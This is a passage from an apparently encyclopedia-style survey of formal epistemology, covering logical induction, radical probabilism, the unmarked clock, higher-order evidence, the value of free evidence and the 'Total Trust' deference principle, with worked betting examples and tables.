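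Let A be a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and suppose her credence in it is 1/2. The troll privately computes a distant digit of π and finds that it is even. Let B be "that digit is even". Her credence in B is also 1/2, and she sees no connection between A and B. Since B is a theorem, so is "if A, then B", and the troll shows her only this second theorem. It rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 1/4. Her credence in A falls to

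(1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

He does the same with other digits, and her credence falls to 1/5, then to 1/9. Each theorem halves her odds on A. When he wants to raise her credence, he shows her theorems of the form "if A is false, then C", each of which doubles the odds. She can end up nearly certain that A is false, then nearly certain that it is true, although nothing she has seen has any bearing on A.

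She mistakenly treats "if A, then B" as all she has learned. She has also learned that the troll chose to show her this theorem rather than "if A is false, then B", which he could just as easily have shown her. The theorems he might show her do not form an evidence partition, because these two are both true whenever B is true. Similarly, someone who hears only the arguments that favor a lawyer's client should not respond as if she had come across them by chance.

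Demski also showed that conditioning on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself, does not solve the problem. Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski presented in "An Untrollable Mathematician" (2018). Eisenstat's reasoner has credences about the whole series of announcements. She treats each new sentence as a random draw from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance, leaving out any that would contradict the earlier ones. As long as nothing she has heard contradicts A, she gives A at least a fixed chance of being the next sentence, so the troll can't push her credence in A below that level. He also can't push it too close to 1, because the same reasoning applies to "not A". Her credences eventually converge.

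Logical inductors resist the troll in another way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence tends to a limit, whatever theorems the prover publishes and in whatever order, as long as a program could generate the list. If the price of A kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one ticket at the bottom of each swing and sell it at the top, gaining 20 cents each time. But the proof rules out only endless swings, so the troll may still mislead the inductor many times before the price settles, and nobody can say in general when it will settle.

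### Learning without conditioning

Unlike the troll's victim, which conditions perfectly, a logical inductor need not update by conditioning. When the prover publishes a sentence ψ, the price of φ does not have to move to its earlier price conditional on ψ. Early on, that conditional price may not make sense. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an inductor that prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, because it has not yet learned how the two are related. Dividing the first price by the second would give a conditional probability of 1,200 percent.

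In "Radical Probabilism" (2020), Demski connects this with a view that Richard Jeffrey defended under the same name. Jeffrey denied that every reasonable change of mind must begin with becoming certain of some proposition, and the glimpse of cloth in poor light is an example of one that doesn't. Demski argues that changes of mind that come from thinking needn't begin that way either. To update by conditioning, a person must be able to say beforehand what she would believe after learning each thing she might learn, and someone who is still working out the consequences of her beliefs can't do this.

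Demski still rules out some changes of mind. Even someone who has given up conditioning as a general rule must satisfy the expectation form of Reflection, because a bookie could profit from any change in her credence that she can predict.

Rescorla reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bets, arguing that the case for conditioning does not extend to Reflection. The two positions are compatible because they concern different reasoners. Rescorla's agent recognises her evidence when she gets it but may be wrong about her own credences. A logical inductor may respond to its evidence in ways it did not foresee, but its knowledge of its own credences becomes arbitrarily accurate.

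Radical probabilism fits the case of the physicist who suddenly recognised the digits of π in his photon measurements, because he had no earlier plan for such a discovery. Demski's requirement would not have determined how confident he should become once he saw the pattern.

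## Agents unsure of their own credences (2011–2026)

Logical inductors come to know their own credences almost exactly, but people may not. Someone who says she is 80 percent confident of catching her train can hardly rule out that her actual credence is 79 or 82 percent. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that a rational person can even be certain of the wrong figure, for example because a brain scanner that is nearly always right has misread her.

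Uchii argued in 1973 that an agent who is mistaken about her own credences is exposed to a sure loss. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6 but she is certain that it is 0.7. She will bet at any odds that her credence is 0.7, and she will lose. Rescorla replies that this is not a sure loss, because her credence could have been 0.7. Someone who bets on heads after a coin has landed tails out of sight will also lose, but nobody calls that a sure loss, because the coin could have landed heads.

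A person may also have good reason to distrust a credence she has now. Suppose a witness is 95 percent confident that John committed a crime, and has strong evidence that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. On the supposition that her credence is 0.95, she may reasonably think his guilt less likely than that. She then violates a version of Reflection with no time gap:

P(A | P(A) = r) = r

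Zollman and Dorst point out that anyone who satisfies this principle for every proposition must know exactly what her credences are, so anyone who doesn't know them exactly violates it for at least one proposition.

Even someone who observes her own mind well can be unsure of her credences. She may believe exactly what her evidence supports but be unsure what that evidence is.

### The unmarked clock

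Timothy Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes a clock with a single hand and no marks on its face. Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 positions, and a woman looks at it from across a room. Before she looks, she gives each position a probability of 1/60. If the hand is at position n, looking lets her rule out every position except n − 1, n and n + 1, and she then gives each of those three a probability of 1/3.

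She knows how good her eyesight is. When the hand is at 20, her evidence is that it is at 19, 20 or 21. If she could tell that this was her evidence, she could work out that the hand was at 20, since no other position would give her the same evidence. But she can't tell, because for all she knows, the hand is at 21 and her evidence is that it is at 20, 21 or 22.

The propositions she might learn therefore overlap. For example, "19, 20 or 21" and "20, 21 or 22" are both true when the hand is at 20, so they cannot belong to the same evidence partition. Yet her evidence is always true, she conditions on it perfectly and she forgets nothing.

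Let A be the proposition that the hand is at 19 or 21.

| Position of the hand | Positions she can't rule out | Her later credence in A | Is A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 | No |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 | No |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 22 | 21, 22, 23 | 1/3 | No |
| Any other | Neither 19 nor 21 among them | 0 | No |

Her later credence in A will be 2/3 only if the hand is at 20, and then A is false. So

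P₀(A | P₁(A) = 2/3) = 0

where Reflection requires 2/3. It also fails for a later credence of 1/3, which she will have at four positions. A is true at two of them, so her present credence in A, given a later credence of 1/3, is 1/2.

The expectation form still holds. Her expected later credence in A is 1/60 × (4 × 1/3 + 2/3) = 1/30, which is her present credence. The same is true of every proposition about the hand, because each position belongs to exactly three of her possible lessons, and she would have a credence of 1/3 in that position after learning any of the three.

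Earlier, the two forms were equivalent when the expectation form covered every bet, including bets on the person's own later credences. That equivalence assumed that she would know those credences. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true and her later credence in A is 2/3. Someone who had that credence and knew it would value the ticket at 67 cents. But the woman knows that the two conditions are never true together, so she values the ticket at nothing both before and after she looks, which is consistent with the expectation form.

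Williamson proves a general result about the probabilities that a person's evidence supports at a single time. If there are finitely many possibilities, each with some initial probability, and the evidence is always true, then the version of Reflection without a time gap holds exactly when the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. The clock illustrates part of the proof:

1. When the hand is at 20, the woman can't rule out that it is at 21.
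2. If it were at 21, her credence in 22 would be 1/3. So at 20 she can't rule out that her credence in 22 is 1/3.
3. Reflection then requires her, on that supposition, to give 22 a credence of 1/3.
4. But at 20 she has already ruled out 22.

He also uses the clock to show that a person can know something while her evidence makes it unlikely that she knows it. When the hand is at 20, she knows that it is at 19, 20 or 21. She would not know this if the hand were anywhere else, so the probability on her evidence that she knows it is 1/3. On a finer dial where she could not rule out the nearest 100 positions on either side, the probability would be 1/201.

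A rational mind might not be in this condition. Schwarz reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that a mind that responds perfectly to its evidence would do best to condition on the proposition that this evidence is its total evidence, and would then always become certain of the hand's position. People cannot do this, which suggests to Schwarz that their belief formation easily misfires. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents make only random errors, whereas the usual versions of the puzzle give them systematic ones. Both objections give noise in the viewer's mind a larger role than Williamson does. His model needs only a limit on what she can tell apart, and he allows that neighbouring positions may look different to her without her being able to detect the difference.

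### Recognising heads but not tails

In Zollman and Dorst's coin case, the agent will recognise heads if the coin lands heads, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her present credence in heads is 0.5 and her expected later credence is 0.75, so even the expectation form of reflection fails. Reflection itself fails too, because she will have a later credence of 0.5 in heads only if the coin lands tails.

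Perception may work like this. In *Updating for Externalists* (2021), Gallow discusses someone who sees a red wall and so has the evidence that it is red. If the wall only looked red, she would lack this evidence, but she could not tell that she lacked it. One can restore the partition by holding that in both cases her evidence is only that the wall looks red. But then she never has evidence about the wall itself, which invites scepticism.

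If the agent noticed after tails that she was not certain of heads, she could conclude that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who do not reach this conclusion, each for a different reason.

The non-introspective agent doesn't know her own credences. When the coin lands tails, she thinks there is an even chance that it landed heads, and she knows that if it landed heads, she is certain that it did. So she is 50 percent confident that she is certain of heads, when she is not.

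The unstable agent does know that her credence in heads is 0.5. But before the toss, she gave no probability to the coin landing heads without her recognising it, and now she gives this a probability of 0.5.

A person who could learn in this lopsided way could also deceive herself on purpose. By arranging to recognise only good news, she could expect to become more confident of whatever she hoped was true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Bernhard Salow objects to the conception of evidence behind such cases because it allows this "biased inquiry". With the clock that has 60 equally probable positions, she couldn't do this for beliefs about the hand, because the expectation form holds there.

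### Three ways to set up the bets

Van Fraassen's bookie needed to know the racegoer's later credence to choose his last bet. Zollman and Dorst compare three rules for what a bookie may learn and when he may use it.

The agent posts a price for each ticket, equal to her credence, and the bookie may buy or sell at that price. Today he buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If tomorrow's price is $1, he does nothing. If it is still 50 cents, he sells her two such tickets. She loses 50 cents either way, because she receives 50 cents today and then either pays out $1 after heads or spends $1 on worthless tickets after tails.

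The non-introspective agent can avoid the problem by noticing that she is about to post 50 cents, realising that she would do so only after tails, and lowering the price to zero. The unstable agent already knows her credence, so she learns nothing new from her price.

**Offered bets.** The bookie now proposes the bets, and the agent accepts any that she thinks fair or better. Today he buys ten heads tickets from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, the coin has landed heads and he stops. She has received $5, spent 99 cents and must pay out on the nine tickets he still holds, so she loses $4.99. If she refuses, the coin has landed tails. He then sells her twenty heads tickets for $10, which she thinks a fair price, and she loses $5 overall.

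The non-introspective agent can learn from her own actions. She would refuse the 99-cent ticket only after tails, so once she has refused it, she should refuse the other twenty. But she learns nothing from an action she would also have taken after heads. If she is offered a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, she accepts it whichever way the coin landed, so her credence stays at 0.5.

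**Fixed offers.** The bookie must decide today what he will offer on both days, whatever the agent does in between. He can still take money from the unstable agent with two tickets:

| | Heads, recognised | Heads, not recognised | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's ticket | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's ticket | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she gives the middle column no probability, so the first ticket is worth 50 cents to her. After tails, she thinks the last two columns are equally likely, so the second ticket is worth $2 to her. If she recognises heads, the second ticket costs her nothing and she takes it.

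No fixed set of offers guarantees a loss for the non-introspective agent. To win money from her after tails, the bookie must offer her a ticket that loses on tails. At even odds, she will accept it only if it would win at least as much on heads as it loses on tails. But she would also accept it after heads, and he would then have to pay her at least as much as he would have won after tails. Adding bets today doesn't change this, since she judges those at even odds too.

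| Setup | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own price |
| Offered bets | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns from her own refusal |
| Fixed offers | Sure loss | No sure loss |

Zollman and Dorst conclude that the unstable agent is incoherent in every setup. Under posted prices and offered bets, the result for the non-introspective agent depends on whether she learns from her actions. If she does, her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she does anything that reveals her credence. If she doesn't, the bookie profits from her bets.

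Dorst and several colleagues proposed in 2021 that fixed offers are the fair test, because they stop the bookie from exploiting information the agent lacks about her own credences. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether this is right. A bookie who reads the agent's posted price uses only what she has just told him, and it is hard to see why she could not use it too. Fixed offers may therefore deny the bookie information that the agent has.

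If the non-introspective agent is incoherent, it isn't obvious what she should do about it. The best remedy would be to start noticing when she isn't certain of heads. If she can't, she could satisfy Reflection by ignoring heads when she sees it and staying at 0.5 in every case, but she would be throwing away information to follow a rule. Raising her present credence to 0.75 doesn't help. If tails then left her at 0.75, her expected later credence would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. Each further increase would raise the average again, until she was certain that a fair coin would land heads. Zollman and Dorst think she may do better to keep violating Reflection, partly because she can still expect to gain by leaving decisions to her later self.

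### Acting on credences one does not know

The bets assume that the agent knows she will act on her credences. If she does know this, she has a perfect test of what they are, which is to offer herself a bet and see whether she takes it. She can stay unsure of her credences only if something makes the test unreliable.

Van Fraassen (2023) objected that a person without introspection could say that rain is 40 percent likely but that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is. Zollman and Dorst reply that this sounds absurd only because we assume that the first half reliably expresses her credence. It would not be odd for her to say that she would guess 40 percent if she had to, but that she may really think the chance is 30 or 50 percent.

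They take one account of this unreliability from cognitive science. In the sampling model, a person with a credence of 0.6 in rain imagines a few possibilities, each with a 60 percent chance of containing rain, and acts on the proportion that do rather than on the 0.6 itself. If she imagines ten, there is about a 37 percent chance that no more than five will contain rain, and she will then act as if her credence were 0.5 or lower. Because her behaviour is inconclusive evidence of her credence, she can watch herself bet and still be unsure what it is, and her violation of Reflection can persist.

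The same noise undermines the betting arguments. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would ordinarily pay $1.50 for a pair of tickets that together return $1. If her choices are noisy, she will sometimes refuse one of the tickets, so she loses money on average but not for certain. A sure loss therefore no longer distinguishes her from someone whose underlying credences are coherent.

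Zollman and Dorst suggest judging the underlying credences as if the noise were absent. But if the agent knew there was no noise, she would regain her perfect test. They could avoid this by stipulating that neither she nor the bookie learns anything about her credences on the second day. That again amounts to fixed offers, and they admit that the stipulation may look cherry-picked. Their defence of lasting violations therefore relies on a plausible theory of how people act and on a notion of coherence that nobody has yet worked out.

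### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The woman who may have taken LSQ distrusts a credence she will have in an hour. A person can also distrust a credence she already has. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot named Aisha calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her gauges and maps support this to degree 0.99. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

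Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. It bears on whether Aisha has reasoned well, but hypoxia makes no difference to the amount of fuel in the tank. She would still be reckless to fly on.

Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, considers a principle that would explain this. It puts the credence that is rational in one's situation where van Fraassen had the later credence:

P(A | the rational credence in A is r) = r

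If Aisha thinks the rational credence in having enough fuel is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.01, the principle requires her to adopt the average, 0.5. It also fits Christensen's example of Brayden, a Republican who is 70 percent confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. If he learns that he often overestimates how likely unpleasant possibilities are and never underestimates it, he should become less confident. Someone who thinks her credence is as likely to be too low as too high can keep it.

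The clock example raises a problem here too. When the hand is at 20, the viewer's evidence supports a credence of 2/3 in "19 or 21". She thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the hand is at 20 and this credence is right, and a 2/3 chance that it is at 19 or 21 and the right credence is only 1/3. Her average estimate of the right credence, weighted by these chances, is 4/9. She therefore thinks that 2/3 is probably too high and certainly not too low, just as Brayden thought of his 70 percent, but she cannot lower it because 2/3 is the credence her evidence supports.

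Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, shows that the conflict extends beyond clocks. Suppose a person thinks that P′ may be the rational set of credences. Christensen's principle requires that, on the supposition that P′ is rational, her credences match those in P′, including the credence P′ assigns to its own rationality. But on that supposition she is certain that P′ is rational, so P′ must assign this credence 1. The same holds for every set of credences she thinks may be rational. It follows that nobody could rationally doubt what it is rational to believe, but surely a pilot at risk of hypoxia should doubt this.

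Elga therefore changes the principle:

P(A | P′ is rational) = P′(A | P′ is rational)

This resembles his rule for gurus, in which one tells the expert that she is the expert before asking for her opinion. If the rational credences are the ones that belong to position 20, the hand must be at 20 and "19 or 21" must be false. Both sides of the new principle are then zero, so the clock viewer satisfies it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks even this principle assumes too much self-knowledge. Robert Stalnaker and others instead reject the clock case, and hold that a rational person cannot be unsure what her evidence is or what it supports.

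### When to heed a warning

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) raises the issue for artificial agents that check their own work. An AI agent correctly infers from a software library's code that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A very reliable evaluator finds no particular error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is misleading, but the part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts it. If the agent keeps its conclusion, it believes something it also judges unjustified, a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

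Agolli sorts the existing views by what they would have the agent do:

- On defeat views, the warning destroys the agent's justification, so it should give up the conclusion. Otherwise it could dismiss every warning by appealing to the very conclusions that the warnings call into question.
- On the right-reason view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, a rational agent cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires. The agent should keep its conclusion and reject the judgement that it is unjustified.
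- On level-splitting views, the code supports the conclusion and the warning supports the doubt, so the agent may rationally have both.

Each view has an unwelcome consequence. Defeat views require Aisha to set aside gauges and maps that are still in front of her. On the right-reason view, she could ignore the altitude. If level-splitting is right, she could make many such calculations, count each answer as correct because she believes it, and conclude from this apparently perfect record that she never had hypoxia.

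Another argument for giving up a conclusion after a warning doesn't depend on which view is right. Lasonen-Aarnio, a level-splitter, argues that people cannot reliably tell misleading warnings from accurate ones, so if most warnings are accurate, giving up the conclusion is the best available policy. According to Agolli, this argument can fail for an AI agent whose process for keeping or dropping conclusions uses information unavailable to its self-assessment.

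Suppose an agent receives 1,000 warnings that its conclusions are ill-founded, and 900 of them are accurate. It gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses one for each ill-founded conclusion it keeps. It scores 0 if it drops everything and −800 if it keeps everything. Now suppose an internal signal is present in 95 percent of the well-founded cases and 5 percent of the others. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, and scores 50. The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has a separate check.

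| | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Signal present, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Signal absent, self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Signal absent, self-assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but letting it veto conclusions would cut the score from 50 to 37. The veto would matter only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

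The rejections still help the agent decide which conclusions to check. If the agent loses 0.2 points for each conclusion it verifies before reporting, and verification catches every mistake, it is worth verifying the 101 disputed conclusions but not the 39 that both processes favour. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt further checking, and should force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves its judgement in the disputed cases.

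The numbers are invented, and the argument shows only that such an agent is possible. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a classifier using a language model's internal states separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (0.85 versus 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But the experiment tested whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and no study has yet shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a warning.

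The agent's two processes could also come to agree without a veto. If the self-assessment included a record, checked against the facts, of how often the conclusions the agent kept were well-founded, then the agent's keeping a conclusion could serve as evidence. In the disputed cases, this would raise the probability that the conclusion was well-founded to 57/101, or about 56 percent. The agent's behaviour would then inform the self-assessment, much as the non-introspective agent learned how the coin had landed from the price she was about to post.

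## Trust as willingness to let the later self decide (1967–2025)

A patient deciding whether to wait for a test result before choosing a treatment is deciding whether to trust her later self with the choice. This question can be stated without Reflection. Decision theorists answered it for the simplest cases before van Fraassen proposed the principle, and their answer also applies to some later selves who violate it.

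### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners.

For example, suppose the medical test is for a disease that an operation would certainly cure. The operation is unpleasant enough to count as a loss of 20 points, while leaving the disease untreated counts as a loss of 100.

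| | Operate | Don't operate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (credence 0.10) | −20 | −10 | Don't operate |
| After a positive result (0.5) | −20 | −50 | Operate |
| After a negative result (0.012) | −20 | −1.2 | Don't operate |

If the patient decides now, she will refuse the operation, with an expected value of −10. If she waits, there is a 0.18 chance that she will choose the operation and a 0.82 chance that she will refuse it. Her expected value from waiting is 0.18 × (−20) + 0.82 × (−1.2), or about −4.6, so the free test is worth 5.4 points to her.

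The general proof uses an evidence partition E₁ to Eₙ. Let V(a) be the present expected value of an option a, and V(a | Eᵢ) its expected value given the evidence Eᵢ.

1. For every option, V(a) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × V(a | Eᵢ). This is the averaging rule for credences applied to payoffs.
2. Let b be the option that looks best now. Deciding now is therefore worth Σ P(Eᵢ) × V(b | Eᵢ).
3. If she waits and learns Eᵢ, she will choose whichever option is best given Eᵢ. Since b is still available, that option is worth at least V(b | Eᵢ).
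4. Each term in the sum for waiting is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the sum for deciding now, and so is the total.

Waiting is strictly better if she thinks she might learn something that would make another option better than b. If she would refuse the operation whatever the test result, the test is worth nothing to her.

Good's proof and Briggs's derivation of Reflection share their main assumptions, which are that the agent will accept exactly one lesson from a partition, that the lesson will be true, and that she will condition on it. Good also assumes that the later self will have the same options and values and will take the option with the highest expected value. If the patient will be too frightened to consent after a positive result, waiting is worth only −10, the same as refusing now. She would do better to sign a form today that authorises the operation if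 the result is positive.

Getting the evidence must also not affect how the options turn out. This condition often fails when other people are watching. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) recounts Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 demonstration that how others respond when someone acquires information can leave people worse off. For example, a dealer who hears that a buyer has had a painting valued may raise the price.

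### Learning that is not conditioning

Good's lessons are propositions, but Brian Skyrms (1990) and Huttegger (2014) extended the result to learning of any kind, including the glimpse of cloth in poor light. They replaced the lesson Eᵢ with "my later credences will be such and such". By reflection, the present self, supposing this, values each option exactly as the later self will. The rest of Good's proof is unchanged.

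Suppose the person looking at the cloth has a credence of 0.5 that it is green, and the glimpse will change this to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if the cloth is green and loses $3 if it isn't. She would refuse it now, since its expected value is −50 cents. If her credence rises to 0.7, the bet will be worth 50 cents and she will accept it. If it falls to 0.3, she will refuse. If she satisfies Reflection, letting her later self decide is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 cents to her today.

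In *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, Myrvold (2010) also derives the theorem from a requirement on learning experiences. Under a further assumption of stability, Myrvold finds that learning cannot have negative expected value for someone who cares only about the quality of her beliefs.

Conversely, if the later self will know her own credences, a present self who would leave every decision to her must satisfy Reflection. In Briggs's version of the case of the woman at the party, her present credence that she will be able to fly, given that she will be 99 percent confident of it, is about 0.003. Suppose a 50-cent ticket pays $1 if she can fly, and is fully refunded unless her later credence is 0.99. If her later self is 99 percent confident, she will buy the ticket and expect to gain 49 cents. Her present self expects to lose nearly 50 cents in that case, so she would rather refuse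 the ticket now than leave the decision to her later self. Wherever the two credences differ, a price between them produces the same disagreement.

This supports Reflection without appealing to a bookie who profits over two days, but only for someone who has reason to leave every decision to her later self. It also relies on the later self's introspection, as van Fraassen's bets did.

### Overlapping lessons

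The economist John Geanakoplos asked in 1989 when evidence is worth having even though the possible lessons overlap. His agents still condition on what they learn. He found three conditions that are together enough to guarantee that free evidence does no harm on average:

- Whatever she learns is true.
- If she is certain of something, she is certain that she is certain of it.
- Any two possible lessons either have nothing in common, or one contains the other.

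The agent who will recognise heads but not tails meets all three conditions. If the coin lands heads, she learns "heads", and if it lands tails, she learns only "heads or tails", which contains the proposition "heads".

The proof starts with the narrowest lessons. Within a lesson that contains no narrower one, the agent does at least as well on average as any fixed option would, because she takes the option that is best given that lesson. Now consider a wider lesson, and let *a* be the option she takes if she learns nothing more specific. Where she does learn something more specific, she does at least as well as *a* on average, by the previous step. Everywhere else, she takes *a*. Since *a* is the best fixed option given the wider lesson, she does at least as well across that lesson as any fixed option would. The same argument applies to successively wider lessons. The widest ones cover every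 possibility and don't overlap, so one can add up their results as Good did.

Learning can do harm when two of the things an agent might learn overlap without either containing the other. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of three boxes in a row. If it is in the middle box, the agent will learn this. If it is in an end box, she will learn only that it is not at the opposite end. Either way, she will then be at least 50 percent confident that it is in the middle, and she will accept a bet that wins $11 if it is there and loses $10 if not. But the bet wins only one time in three, so she now expects her later self to lose $3 on average and would prefer to refuse the bet today.

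### From decisions to credences

Geanakoplos's agent always conditions one set of starting credences on a proposition, but many later selves and most other experts do not. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues drop this restriction in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They propose that deferring to someone means being willing to give them "power of attorney" over any decision. Whatever the options, the present self must expect the choice recommended by the expert's credences to do at least as well as any option she could pick herself. The expert can be a later self, and may be unsure what her own credences are.

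Dorst and colleagues wanted an equivalent rule that relates the two sets of credences directly. Elga's revised principle, which involves telling the expert that she is the expert before asking for her opinion, is too weak. Suppose a coin has landed, and a man is always 80 percent confident of the side it did not land on. He doesn't know that he is like this in the present case, but if someone told him his exact credences, he could work out how the coin had landed. A woman with a credence of 0.5 in heads can therefore satisfy Elga's principle towards him, even though he will always choose the wrong side if she lets him choose which one to bet on.

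A rule with an inequality excludes this man:

P₀(A | P₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

The present self must be at least 80 percent confident of A on the supposition that the later self will be at least 80 percent confident of it. Unlike Reflection, this rule allows the later self to be unsure of her own credences. She might not know that her credence in A is at least 0.8, but one would expect learning this to make her more confident of A, not less.

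Even this does not justify leaving every decision to the later self. A computer search found a case with three possibilities in which the rule holds for every proposition and every conditional credence, yet every possible later self would accept a bet that the present self would refuse.

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 | Estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bet pays | $29 | −$3 | −$13 | |
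| Present credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
| Later credences in possibility 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | $6.90 |
| Later credences in possibility 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | $0.30 |
| Later credences in possibility 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.60 |

The present self is certain that the later estimate will be at least 30 cents, but her own estimate is below zero. Total Trust rules this out by applying the inequality to every quantity X, such as a payoff or a number of inches of rain:

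Exp₀(X | Exp₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here Exp₀ and Exp₁ are the present and later expected values. Applied to −X, the rule also requires the present estimate of X to be at most t, given that the later one is at most t. Together, the two requirements do not imply that the present estimate is exactly t given that the later one is exactly t, because neither is conditional on that exact value.

### Why Total Trust is enough

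Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when the present self would leave every decision to the later one.

Suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity X because the present estimate of X, given that the later estimate is at least 10, is only 7. If the later self can choose between X and a fixed payment slightly below 10, but above every estimate under 10 that she might have, she will take X whenever her estimate is at least 10 and the payment otherwise. The present self thinks X is worth only 7 in the cases where the later self would take it, and so would rather settle on the payment now.

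The other half of the proof is less obvious. Leaving aside ties between options, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the present self would rather take some option b than let the later self choose. For each option a, let D(a) be the payoff of a minus the payoff of whatever the later self chooses. The present estimate of D(b) is positive.
2. If the later estimate of D(b) could never be positive, Total Trust would not allow the present estimate to be positive either. So in some situation the later self will think that b would do better than what she is about to choose. This can happen only if she is unsure what she will choose.
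3. Over all the options and all the situations, find the largest later estimate of any D(a), and call it t. In the situation where it occurs, a must be the option that the later self thinks best, since she subtracts the same amount from every option. She therefore chooses a. The same is true in any other situation where her estimate of D(a) reaches t.
4. So whenever the later estimate of D(a) is at least t, she chooses a, and D(a) is zero. The present estimate of D(a) on that supposition is zero too, which is less than t, so Total Trust fails.

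The result also explains which agents a bookie can beat with offers he fixes in advance. If the present self prefers b to the later self's choice, the bookie can sell her a ticket today that pays D(b) minus a cent, and tomorrow let her later self exchange b for any option on the list. Together, the deals cost her a cent whatever happens. If she satisfies Total Trust, no such pair of offers exists.

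### The coin

The agent who will recognise heads but not tails violates Reflection and even its expectation form. To test whether she satisfies Total Trust, take any quantity that equals h if the coin lands heads and k if it lands tails. Her present estimate is the midpoint, (h + k)/2. Her later estimate will be h after heads and will stay at the midpoint after tails.

- If h is larger than k, her later estimate is at least the midpoint in both cases. For any threshold up to the midpoint, the supposition tells her nothing, and her present estimate meets the threshold. Only heads can take the later estimate above the midpoint, and then the quantity really is worth h.
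- If h is smaller than k, the same reasoning applies to thresholds up to h. Only tails can take the later estimate above h. It is then the midpoint, while the quantity is worth k, which is more.

Total Trust holds for every quantity that depends on the coin, because after tails she will choose as she would now, and after heads she will make the best possible choice.

| Bet | If she decides now | After heads | After tails | Value of leaving it to her later self |
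|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$3 on heads, −$4 on tails | Refuses: $0 | Accepts: +$3 | Refuses: $0 | $1.50 |
| +$4 on heads, −$3 on tails | Accepts: $0.50 | Accepts: +$4 | Accepts: −$3 | $0.50 |
| −$3 on heads, +$4 on tails | Accepts: $0.50 | Refuses: $0 | Accepts: +$4 | $2.00 |

If she instead obeyed Reflection by ignoring heads, she would make the same choices tomorrow as today and gain nothing by waiting. Zollman and Dorst consider this worse in this respect.

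Her losses to a bookie who trades at her posted prices are consistent with Total Trust. Total Trust guarantees only that she will do well when her options are the same however the coin lands, and here her options depend on the coin because her prices do.

### The clock

The woman who looks at the unmarked clock does not satisfy Total Trust. Let A again be the proposition that the hand is at 19 or 21. Her later credence in A reaches 2/3 only when the hand is at 20, which makes A false. Her present credence in A, given that her later credence is at least 2/3, is therefore 0, but Total Trust requires it to be at least 2/3. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if A is true and loses $3 if it is false. Her later self will accept the bet only if her credence in A is at least 3/5. This happens only when the hand is at 20, so she will lose if she accepts. Before looking, she therefore expects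 to lose $3 × 1/60 = 5 cents by leaving the bet to her later self, which she could avoid by refusing it now.

Failing Total Trust means only that there is at least one decision she should make now rather than leave to her later self. She can still expect to gain by looking before she makes other decisions. For example, a bet that wins $3 if the hand is at 20 and loses $1 otherwise is a bad one today, but her later self will accept it only when the hand is at 19, 20 or 21, for an expected gain of $(3 − 1 − 1)/60, or about 2 cents.

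The coin and clock examples also show that the expectation form of Reflection is a poor predictor of whether a later self will choose well.

| Later self | Reflection | Expectation form | Total Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient after her test | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The agent who recognises only heads | Fails | Fails | Holds |
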